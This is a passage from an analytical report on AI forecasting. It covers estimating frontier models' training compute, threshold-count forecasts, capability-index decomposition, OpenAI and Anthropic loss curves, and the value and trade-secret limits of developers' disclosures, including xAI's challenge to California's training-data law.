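Nesov also switched from assuming 8-bit training to 16-bit, which takes about twice as long per operation on an H100, so a fourfold cut in operations only halved the estimated hardware, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

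Nesov could instead have kept the old size and cut the tokens to a quarter, but based the choice on the price of using Claude. At that price, a much smaller model would have implied implausible profit margins unless the chips also ran less efficiently than assumed, so Nesov lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40%. The new figures all fit the ceiling, but so would many other combinations, and the ceiling alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

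#### What would prove the estimate wrong

A forecaster who puts the training compute of Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below 10^26 operations should write down what would change that view. A legal filing that placed one of them above the threshold would change it. So would a credible report that Anthropic had trained one for three months on 100,000 H100s, because at 40% utilisation that cluster would perform about 3 × 10^26 16-bit operations in that time.

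Nesov's comment includes a guess that could eventually be tested. Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. If Anthropic later places that model below 10^26 as well, the guess will have been at least 15 times too high, and the assumption that flagship training runs keep growing will need more than a small correction.

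### Forecasts of how many models cross a threshold

Errors in estimates for individual models carry over into forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median forecast of about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026.

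Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. In its median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. It then projects how many notable models developers will release and how many will be trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it draws models at random from the resulting distribution and counts those above the threshold.

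| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI also added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered the investment figures. This check is useful for any forecast that multiplies several growing quantities.

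The two forecasts look consistent. If growth is steady between Epoch AI's median counts for 2027 and 2030, there will be about 120 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. But both teams used Epoch AI's list of notable models, so any gap in that list affects both forecasts.

#### The record so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out. To reach Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028, the count would have to grow by 70 to 273 models in three and a half years, or 20 to 78 a year. The first 33 took a little over two years, about 15 a year, so even the bottom of the range requires some acceleration.

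The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI's rule is to count each new training run once and ignore later versions built on it, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model. But the list has separate entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which have the same pretraining loss, and for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses are almost identical (0.902 to 0.904). If each group shares one pretraining run, the count falls to 30.

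Speculative estimates also make it hard to count the models above a threshold when some are close to it. Epoch AI's central estimates put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 and Claude Sonnet 4 below it, but with the interval for speculative estimates, their chances of being above it are 58% and 37%. Adding these probabilities gives an expected count of 0.95, almost the same as counting Opus 4 alone. But the forecaster can also use them to calculate a 27% chance that neither model is above the threshold and a 21% chance that both are, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because Epoch AI compared both models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so both outcomes are probably somewhat more likely.

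#### The effect of Anthropic's statement

Anthropic's statement should lower forecasts of how many models exceed the 10^26 threshold, but how much depends on whether other developers are in the same position. Suppose Epoch AI's forecast of 30 such models for the start of 2027 included six from Anthropic, and only two of those actually exceed the threshold. The total would fall to 26, a small change compared with the gap between 10 and 80 in the outer scenarios.

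The effect is much larger if every developer's runs are half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) smaller than the trend implied. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the industry would reach each count about nine months late. The figure for the start of 2027 would drop from 30 to about 13, close to Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

The smaller change seems more likely, although the evidence is thin. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, other companies needed more compute to train comparable models, so more of their runs would exceed 10^26.

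The forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold hardly changes, because a model that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26 is still above it. The count would fall only if some Claude models were below 10^25, and "considerably less" than 10^26 doesn't show that any were.

Even a correct count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would now be a weaker guide to how many highly capable models exist. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. If so, a forecaster who used the count to estimate the number of frontier models would miss some of the strongest.

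#### Scoring the forecasts

Scoring these projections properly at the end of 2028 will require agreement on what counts. A forecaster should state in advance which dataset will be used, when the count will be taken, whether several releases from one pretraining run count once, and how to treat models with no compute estimate. If outsiders still can't estimate compute for most new flagships, the recorded count could fall short of 45 even though far more than 45 models had crossed 10^26 FLOP. Publishing a low count of models with good evidence and a high count that includes plausible ones would make this uncertainty visible.

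### Recurring errors and how to spot them

Experienced observers make some of these mistakes too. When Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, Willison mistook its 35 billion active parameters for the total and was impressed that a model smaller than ones he often runs on his laptop performed so well. He corrected his post after finding in Microsoft's technical paper that the total was 1 trillion.

His mistake was the reverse of the one that produced the false floor for Inkling. It would have understated the memory needed to run the model by a factor of almost 30, but it wouldn't have affected an estimate of training compute.

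| Error | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|
| Using total parameters as active ones | The compute estimate is 10 to 30 times higher than for open models of similar total size and data |
| Using active parameters as the total | The model needs far more memory than its supposed size implies |
| Entering a floor or ceiling as the value | Many models in the dataset have the same round figure, such as 10 trillion tokens |
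| Counting one source several times | Estimates agree more closely than their stated errors would allow |
| Applying "most" to every model | A company-wide ceiling moves the estimate for its largest model as much as for its others |
| Mixing definitions of compute | A model crosses a threshold when the forecaster adds synthetic data or an earlier training run |
| Counting releases as training runs | Successive models have the same pretraining loss or make the same rare mistakes |
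| Inferring compute from scores, then predicting scores from compute | The fit is better for closed models than for open models with published figures |
| Treating missing figures as small ones | The number of large models levels off in the most recent year |

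## Going from training scale to a capability forecast

A forecaster with a sound estimate of a model's training compute still has to work out how much capability that compute adds. The next model will also gain from better methods, more reinforcement learning and more computation when it answers. Since late 2024, these other gains have probably been larger than the gains from training compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale for adding them up because it covers models of very different ages. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.

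### The forecast as a sum

If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the forecast is a sum:

next score = current score + a × ΔC + a × ΔE + R + T

- **ΔC** is the growth in training compute, in orders of magnitude.
- **ΔE** is algorithmic progress in pretraining, also in orders of magnitude. If new methods need a tenth of the compute for the same result, ΔE is 1.
- **a** is the number of ECI points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.
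- **R** is the gain from reinforcement learning, in points.
- **T** is the gain from inference-time compute, meaning the computation a model uses while answering.

To forecast a score on a particular test, a forecaster also needs to convert the index into a score on that test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on past data. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a measure of general ability and convert it into the benchmark score. The extra step adds some error, but a general measure averages out the quirks of single tests.

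### What a tenfold error in compute does

A forecaster can estimate *a* roughly from a family of open models, because a developer usually trains the different sizes at about the same time with the same methods. Within each of the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, Meta trained every size on the same amount of text, so compute rises in proportion to parameter count. In the original Llama family, the largest model processed 40% more text than the smallest, so compute rose faster than parameter count.

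| Models | Increase in compute | ECI scores | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10× | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama, 7B to 65B | 13× | 96.0 to 109.7 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8× | 125.5 to 129.0 | 5 |

The gain seems to shrink as models improve, but the scores are too uncertain to confirm this. The 90% intervals for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap. A range of 5 to 15 points is reasonable, and the lower end is more plausible at the frontier.

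The next table converts the error factors that Epoch AI attaches to its compute estimates into ECI points.

| Error in compute | If a = 5 | If a = 10 | If a = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 ("confident") | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Factor of 10 ("likely") | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Factor of 31 ("speculative") | 7.5 | 15 | 22 |

The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in compute shifts the forecast by about four months of progress if a is at its low value, and 13 months if it is at its high value.

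That applies when the error affects only one of the two models. If a forecaster overestimates the compute of the current model and the next one by the same factor, the estimated growth between them is still right, and so is the forecast. A developer's statement that its next model used five times the compute of its last one is therefore more useful here than an exact figure for either model alone.

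### Algorithmic progress

Comparing models that used similar compute at different dates gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 113.6. Nine months later, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 116.3. After a small adjustment for the difference in compute, the gain from better methods and data comes to between 4 and 5 points a year.

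The same gain is much less certain when expressed as compute. It equals a 2-fold annual improvement in efficiency if a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and nearly 7-fold if it adds 5. The scores are also uncertain enough that the true gain could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Meta trained the small model on far more text than is efficient for its size, to make it cheap to run, so this comparison probably understates the progress.

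Other comparisons overstate it because later models are more likely to have seen a benchmark's questions during training. More of the later models have also had reasoning training, whose effect belongs in a different term of the sum. The selection effects described earlier, such as strong developers choosing to use less data, also inflate estimates.

The efficiency gain from a training method can also depend on how much compute is used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A forecaster who relied on the gain measured in small experiments would miss most of the benefit at the frontier. A forecaster who learned that a model had used much less compute than expected might have to lower their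 estimates of both its compute and the efficiency gain from its methods.

Capability scores can rise without any increase in training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 and scores 129. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later and scores 149. At 5 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the drop in compute should have lowered Inkling's score by 3 to 8 points, so other factors added 22 to 28 points in two years. Some of that gain came from larger models, since Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling partly on the outputs of other companies' models. The smaller Inkling-Small scores 150, which is within the margin of error of Inkling's score.

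### Reinforcement learning and inference

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 help isolate gains made after pretraining. If two models have nearly the same loss but different scores, later training or inference probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, as do GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The other two pairs in the table have almost identical published losses.

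| Models with similar loss | ECI scores | Gain | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 130.0 and 141.8 | 12 | 8 months |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18 | 11 months |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21 | 14 months |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27 | 33 months |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, which makes the gap four points wider. The scores depend on the version of the index, but every version shows a large gain that the loss doesn't capture.

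These gains needed little training compute at first. In a 2025 article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

Adding that compute to C in the formula would badly understate its effect. A 10% increase is 0.04 orders of magnitude, which adds at most 0.6 ECI points at the slopes above, whereas the difference between GPT-4o and o1 is about 14 points. Forecasters therefore need a separate term for reinforcement learning, even if their total compute figure includes it.

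#### Whether the gain can continue

Reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025, according to the same Epoch AI article, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. One more tenfold increase, from 10% of pretraining compute, would make the two equal. After that, reinforcement learning compute could keep growing that fast only if it took up almost all of the compute budget or the budget itself grew much faster.

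*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion from around the time of Grok 4 and GPT-5, suggested that the acceleration might be a one-time gain. If it stopped soon, it would have moved the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

The index showed no such slowdown, and Epoch AI's fit is a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. The index alone doesn't refute the argument, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and may have made up for fading gains from reinforcement learning.

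#### Inference-time compute

OpenAI's "Pro" versions give a rough idea of how much scores rise with extra computation at the time of answering. The Pro version scores 1.8 points above the standard model for GPT-5.2, 2.1 points above it for GPT-5.4, and 3.0 points above it for GPT-5.5. These gains are small compared with those in the table above, but they measure only the effect of adding computation to a model that already reasons at length.

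Separating the first, larger step from reinforcement learning is much harder. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens within the same few months. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the study's four capability measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. Forecasts of performance under tight limits should probably use a smaller reinforcement learning term.

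### Which term dominates

Epoch AI's two trend lines give rough central values for the sum. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. If compute grew fourfold a year and each tenfold increase added 5 points, compute contributed 3 of those points and methods the other 3. At 10 points per tenfold increase, compute would account for all 6 and leave none for methods, which is one reason to prefer the lower slope. With reasoning models, the rate rose to 14 points a year, which leaves the additional 8 for reinforcement learning and inference.

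The uncertainties below are judgements. For compute, one standard deviation is a factor of two in growth and 2.5 points in the slope. For reinforcement learning and inference, the range runs from the gains nearly stopping to almost doubling.

| Term | Central gain over one year | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 | 2.25 | 15% |
| Pretraining methods | 3 | 2 | 12% |
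| Reinforcement learning and inference | 8 | 5 | 73% |
| Total | 14 | 5.8 | 100% |

The 90% interval for the total is 14 plus or minus 9.6 points. If the developer disclosed exactly how much its compute would grow, the interval would shrink only to plus or minus 9.2, because the forecaster would still not know how many points the extra compute or reinforcement learning would add.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, which makes the interval too wide if past trends continue. Forecasters know the index's total growth better than they know how much each factor contributed, so if they attribute too much of it to compute, they attribute too little to something else, and the errors cancel.

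Errors in dividing past progress between compute and methods stop cancelling when the trend in one of them changes. Suppose one forecaster divides a past gain of six points a year equally between compute and methods, while another thinks compute barely grew and credits methods with all six. Both forecast six points for the next year if nothing changes. If a chip shortage then stops compute from growing, the first forecasts three points and the second still forecasts six. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports the second view, at least for that company, because its models kept improving.

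### OpenAI's loss curve

A published loss curve combines the compute and methods terms into one measurement. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For every token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

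OpenAI's loss figure for o3 and GPT-4o is about 0.90. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities these models assigned to the correct next token was about 41% (e^(−0.90) ≈ 0.41). A loss of 0.69 would correspond to 50%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Loss on public text, by contrast, can fall just because a model has memorised it. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff describing the internal codebase as "a very good held out", because they know it isn't public.

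But the sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it contains only code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. Increasing that share would probably lower this loss more than it improved the model's performance in history or medicine.

#### The break in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model also on OpenAI's chart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

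That range makes a large difference to a forecast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss was 0.90 in February 2026, reaching 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate of 0.022 a year and about 15 months at the new one. It would take 11 months if the new rate is ten times the old one, and 27 months if it is only four times. The date could therefore be anywhere from January 2027 to May 2028, before allowing for any change in the trend. Pachocki also writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, so even an accurate forecast of the loss wouldn't be enough to predict them.

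#### Explanations for the break

Larger training runs and better methods are the obvious explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) combines them in a more specific explanation, which gw thinks METR should have included as the default. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its chip supply kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ideas and use the spare chips in quick succession.

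The timing allows for another large training run after Spud, a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. Such a run would take three to four months, and gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If OpenAI has instead made a lasting improvement in how fast it finds better methods, the loss should keep falling at the new rate. The two explanations fit the 2026 points equally well, so a forecaster has to give weight to each until more models are on the curve.

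GPT-4.5 is another reason for caution about the two-line fit. It reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss 14 months earlier, in February 2025, apparently because it was much larger than the models released around the same time. OpenAI then went back to releasing models with higher losses, so part of the apparent stagnation before 2026 reflects which model sizes it chose to release.

A change in measurement could also have flattened the earlier part of the curve. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer tokens raises the average loss per token, because each token carries more information. That would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain a steep fall among the 2026 models if they all used the same tokenizer.

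Raschka asks for each model's training compute, the most useful missing figure. A forecaster could then plot the models against compute and see whether the 2026 models lie on the same line as the older ones. If they do, larger runs explain the break, but if they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods improved. Davidson also wants companies to publish their own measurements of algorithmic progress, which would help show how much of an improvement depends on scale.

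### Why Anthropic's curve isn't directly comparable

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's curve, less than a third of o3's loss. Yet o3, released two months later, scores five points higher on the ECI.

The two companies tested different text and also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if a model assigns a word a 25% probability and the tokenizer treats the word as one token, the loss is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. If another tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the model assigns each a 50% probability, the loss is 0.69 per token, although the model predicts the word equally well.

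Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but both companies would still have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's private code is a poor choice because OpenAI would have to disclose it to the other company.

The shapes of the curves are more comparable. If a company keeps its test and tokenizer fixed, a bend in its curve means its own progress changed speed, whatever the scale. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This somewhat supports gw's explanation, because a backlog specific to OpenAI should produce a sharper bend there than at a rival that never stopped improving its pretraining. The slopes still aren't directly comparable, because a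 fall of 0.05 means something different on each test.

### Why the index didn't bend with the loss

A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's loss or only the ECI would have missed a change in the other's trend. The ECI began rising faster in September 2024, when the loss was almost flat. The loss began falling faster in 2026, but according to METR, the ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on their existing trends.

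Reinforcement learning explains the earlier mismatch, and Kaplan describes the same effect at Anthropic, in Techkoll's account of his essay.

Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis for the later one on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better use of output tokens has varied over time across OpenAI's models. Because models can use output tokens flexibly on the indices, rapid gains in one could follow rapid gains in the other with no visible break in the total.

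This is plausible, and it fits the idea that pretraining replaced reinforcement learning as the main source of progress. But METR describes its research notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and the hypothesis works only if the two changes roughly offset each other. A simpler possibility is that the index was too noisy to show a modest acceleration after only a few months. The scores released that autumn make this more likely.

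### Extrapolating the index directly

A forecaster can avoid the decomposition by extending the ECI trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To calculate a prediction interval, it refitted the line to 500 resampled sets of scores and added the usual scatter of models around the line.

| Date | Trend | 90% prediction interval | Actual record |
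|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2–176.4 | |

The actual scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By then, Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average. GPT-6 Astra was above the line but well within the interval. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the interval, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call this result notable but stress that it is a single data point.

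A released model has already scored 174 and the record can't fall, so the trend's forecast of 170 for January needs changing. The forecaster should remove the part of the distribution below 174 and consider whether the trend line itself is too low.

#### Separate trends for each company

Part of the answer may be which company leads. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. In this account, each company roughly doubled its rate of improvement once. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration, so it is now the faster of the two again and has taken over the frontier.

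Epoch AI's scores support the Anthropic half of this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic later, as nostalgebraist suspects, the industry has no reason to expect another doubling in the next year. But Anthropic's current rate would still be a better guide to its next model than the 14-point trend for the whole frontier.

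#### Models outsiders can't see

Extrapolation also misses models that developers haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and scores rise 14 points a year, the public record is 3.5 points behind. At 29 points a year, the rate on a chart METR published of Anthropic's models, the gap would be about seven points.

That chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart without some of the models and trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the points quite well. Outsiders don't know which unreleased models the points represent, so they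 can't easily choose between this explanation and METR's steeper line.

The chart also uses a different index, so its points shouldn't go straight into Epoch AI's forecast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. If so, a company that improved mainly at coding would appear to speed up more on Anthropic's index.

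### How the old trend would have done

A capability forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the inputs or misjudged what they would yield, and the missed score alone doesn't show which. The ECI allows a rough test. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, gives a score of about 144. The actual record was 162, so a forecaster who relied on the old trend would have been about 19 points too low.

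If compute alone explained that miss, developers would have had to use about 75 times as much as the old trend implied, assuming 10 points per tenfold increase, or about 18 times as much assuming 15 points. Anthropic's ceiling makes this very hard to believe for models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 and probably took less than 10^26 FLOP. Nearly all of the error must have come from developers getting more out of their compute, mainly through reinforcement learning and inference.

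Forecasts of compute may even have been too high. If Anthropic is typical, forecasters who extrapolated the growth of training runs expected larger models than companies needed. Their overestimate of compute would have partly offset their underestimate of everything else, so correcting only the compute figure would have made their capability forecasts less accurate.

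## Deciding how finely developers should report

Whether developers should have to report finer figures depends on how much outsiders would learn beyond what they could already guess, and on what rivals would learn. The gain to outsiders is easier to measure.

### How much information an answer carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a forecaster is already almost sure of the answer, hearing it is worth much less. For a form with several boxes, the expected information is

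H = −Σ p × log2(p)

where p is the probability that the developer ticks a given box, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the boxes.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate for the text data behind a frontier model is a bell curve in log10 tokens, with a mean of 13.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. That puts the central estimate at 32 trillion tokens and the 90% interval at 12 to 82 trillion. These numbers are illustrative, as are the ones for compute below. The forecaster gives the EU's top box a 97.7% chance and the middle box 2.3%:

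H = 0.977 × 0.033 + 0.023 × 5.46 ≈ 0.16 bits

Most of that 0.16 bits comes from the small chance that a developer doesn't tick the top box. When a developer does tick it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all did for their flagship models, the forecaster gains only 0.03 bits.

For training compute, the table reuses the made-up prior from the earlier example of updating on a ceiling, in which log10 C has a mean of 25.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

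| What the developer reports | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Text above or below 10 trillion tokens | 0.16 |
| Text below 10, from 10 to 30, or above 30 trillion tokens | 1.13 |
| Compute above or below 10^25 FLOP | 0.40 |
| Compute above or below 10^26 FLOP | 0.85 |
| Compute relative to both thresholds | 1.21 |
| Compute in bands of one order of magnitude | 1.25 |
| Compute in bands of half an order of magnitude | 2.10 |
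| Compute to within 30% | 2.9 |

Adding a boundary at 30 trillion tokens would make the text question about seven times as informative. For compute, publicly stating whether a model exceeds each of the two thresholds already in EU and Californian law would be nearly as informative as a full set of bands one order of magnitude wide, provided developers counted the same operations for both thresholds. Such bands would be about as precise as Epoch AI's highest-confidence estimates. They are more informative when the forecaster starts out knowing less, providing about 2 bits of information instead of 1.25 if the prior is as wide as one of Epoch AI's speculative estimates.

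The last row shows what the EU's AI Office receives when a developer notifies it of a large model. Two exact significant figures would provide about 7 bits, but the 30% tolerance removes more than half of that.

Bits don't measure usefulness, though. Exact compute figures would barely narrow a one-year capability forecast, because most of the uncertainty lies in reinforcement learning. They help much more in estimating how fast methods are improving. In the earlier case, a developer might have used either 5 or 50 times as much compute as last year. With bands of one order of magnitude, either increase could leave the two models one band apart, so the forecaster might not be able to tell which had happened. With bands half as wide, the forecaster could always tell, because a fivefold increase moves the model up one or two bands and a fiftyfold increase moves it up three or four.

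#### Thresholds that go out of date

If typical compute grows fourfold a year, the 10^26 question in the example still provides 0.85 bits after one year, but only 0.22 after two and about 0.01 after three, because by then nearly every frontier model is above the line. Nearly every frontier model already falls in the EU's top text box.

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within one order of magnitude of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, while the number crossing any fixed threshold would grow faster each year. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants a steady caseload, but it is less useful to forecasters because it gives only a ratio between two models, and the size of the largest run may be secret. Fixed bands, with a new one added at the top every year or two, would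 serve forecasters better.

### What rivals could learn

Rivals can often do more with a training compute figure than forecasters can, because they know exactly how much compute their own models took. Suppose a company used 10^26 FLOP and finds that a competitor got the same benchmark scores with 2 × 10^25. It now knows that a fivefold reduction in compute is possible, though not how to achieve it, and can decide whether to put more researchers on the problem. If the competitor had reported only a band from 10^25 to 10^26, the company would know only that the reduction was somewhere between nothing and tenfold.

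Parameter counts would let outsiders estimate what a model costs to run. Processing a million tokens with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^17 operations, which costs about 28 cents on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed. A large customer paying several dollars per million input tokens could use that figure to bargain, and a rival could use it to judge how far it could cut its own prices. Parameter and training token counts together would also show how the developer balanced model size against data, which companies decide partly through expensive experiments.

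Some developers also treat secrecy as a safety measure. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A company worried about an AI race has some reason to withhold techniques that would help its competitors move faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, and outsiders can't check which motive applies to a passage they can't read.

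The security argument is weaker for totals. A thief could use a parameter count to estimate the size of the file to steal (2 terabytes for a trillion parameters at two bytes each), but that is little help. A reputation for efficient training could make a company a more attractive target, but Anthropic has already announced that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Developers can fairly object that exact figures look more comparable than they are. Companies count synthetic data differently and use different tokenizers, and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published can't be compared point by point. Reporting in wider bands only partly solves this, since two counting methods can still put the same model in different bands. A better solution is for each developer to state what it counted.

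#### The European Commission's compromise

The European Commission had to weigh these objections against the interests of copyright holders and others when it designed the public summary. It held a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, and later took comments from 111 stakeholders. It describes the result as a "careful balancing exercise", with different levels of detail for different data sources to protect trade secrets. It also wanted to minimize the administrative burden. A developer that can't recover some information about a model released before August 2025 may leave a gap if it explains why.

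The Commission lets developers report the size of their training data in broad ranges, but it requires much more detail about scraped websites. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, while smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A rival looking for data it lacks would learn more from that list than from an exact token count. So the size ranges are probably broad because copyright holders have little use for a total, not because the total is unusually sensitive.

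### xAI's challenge to California's law

xAI argues that the total is sensitive too. In December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's training-data law. Its complaint lists the number of tokens among the facts it should not have to disclose, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

Under California law, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that its dataset sizes qualify. It says rivals who knew them could work out what xAI has, what they lack and how to fill the gap. To show that it tried to keep the sizes secret, xAI cites confidentiality agreements and rules that give employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as they need them. It adds that consumers care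 how a model performs and have no use for technical details about its training, so only competitors would benefit from disclosure.

The first part of this argument is much more convincing for data sources than for dataset sizes. If a rival learned that xAI had trained on an obscure legal archive, it could get the archive. If a rival that had trained on 25 trillion tokens learned that xAI had used 40 trillion, it would know that it had less data but not which data it was missing.

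xAI made three constitutional claims: that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) gives a detailed account of the order. Bernal accepted that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement and so had the right to sue, but found that it hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of the three claims.

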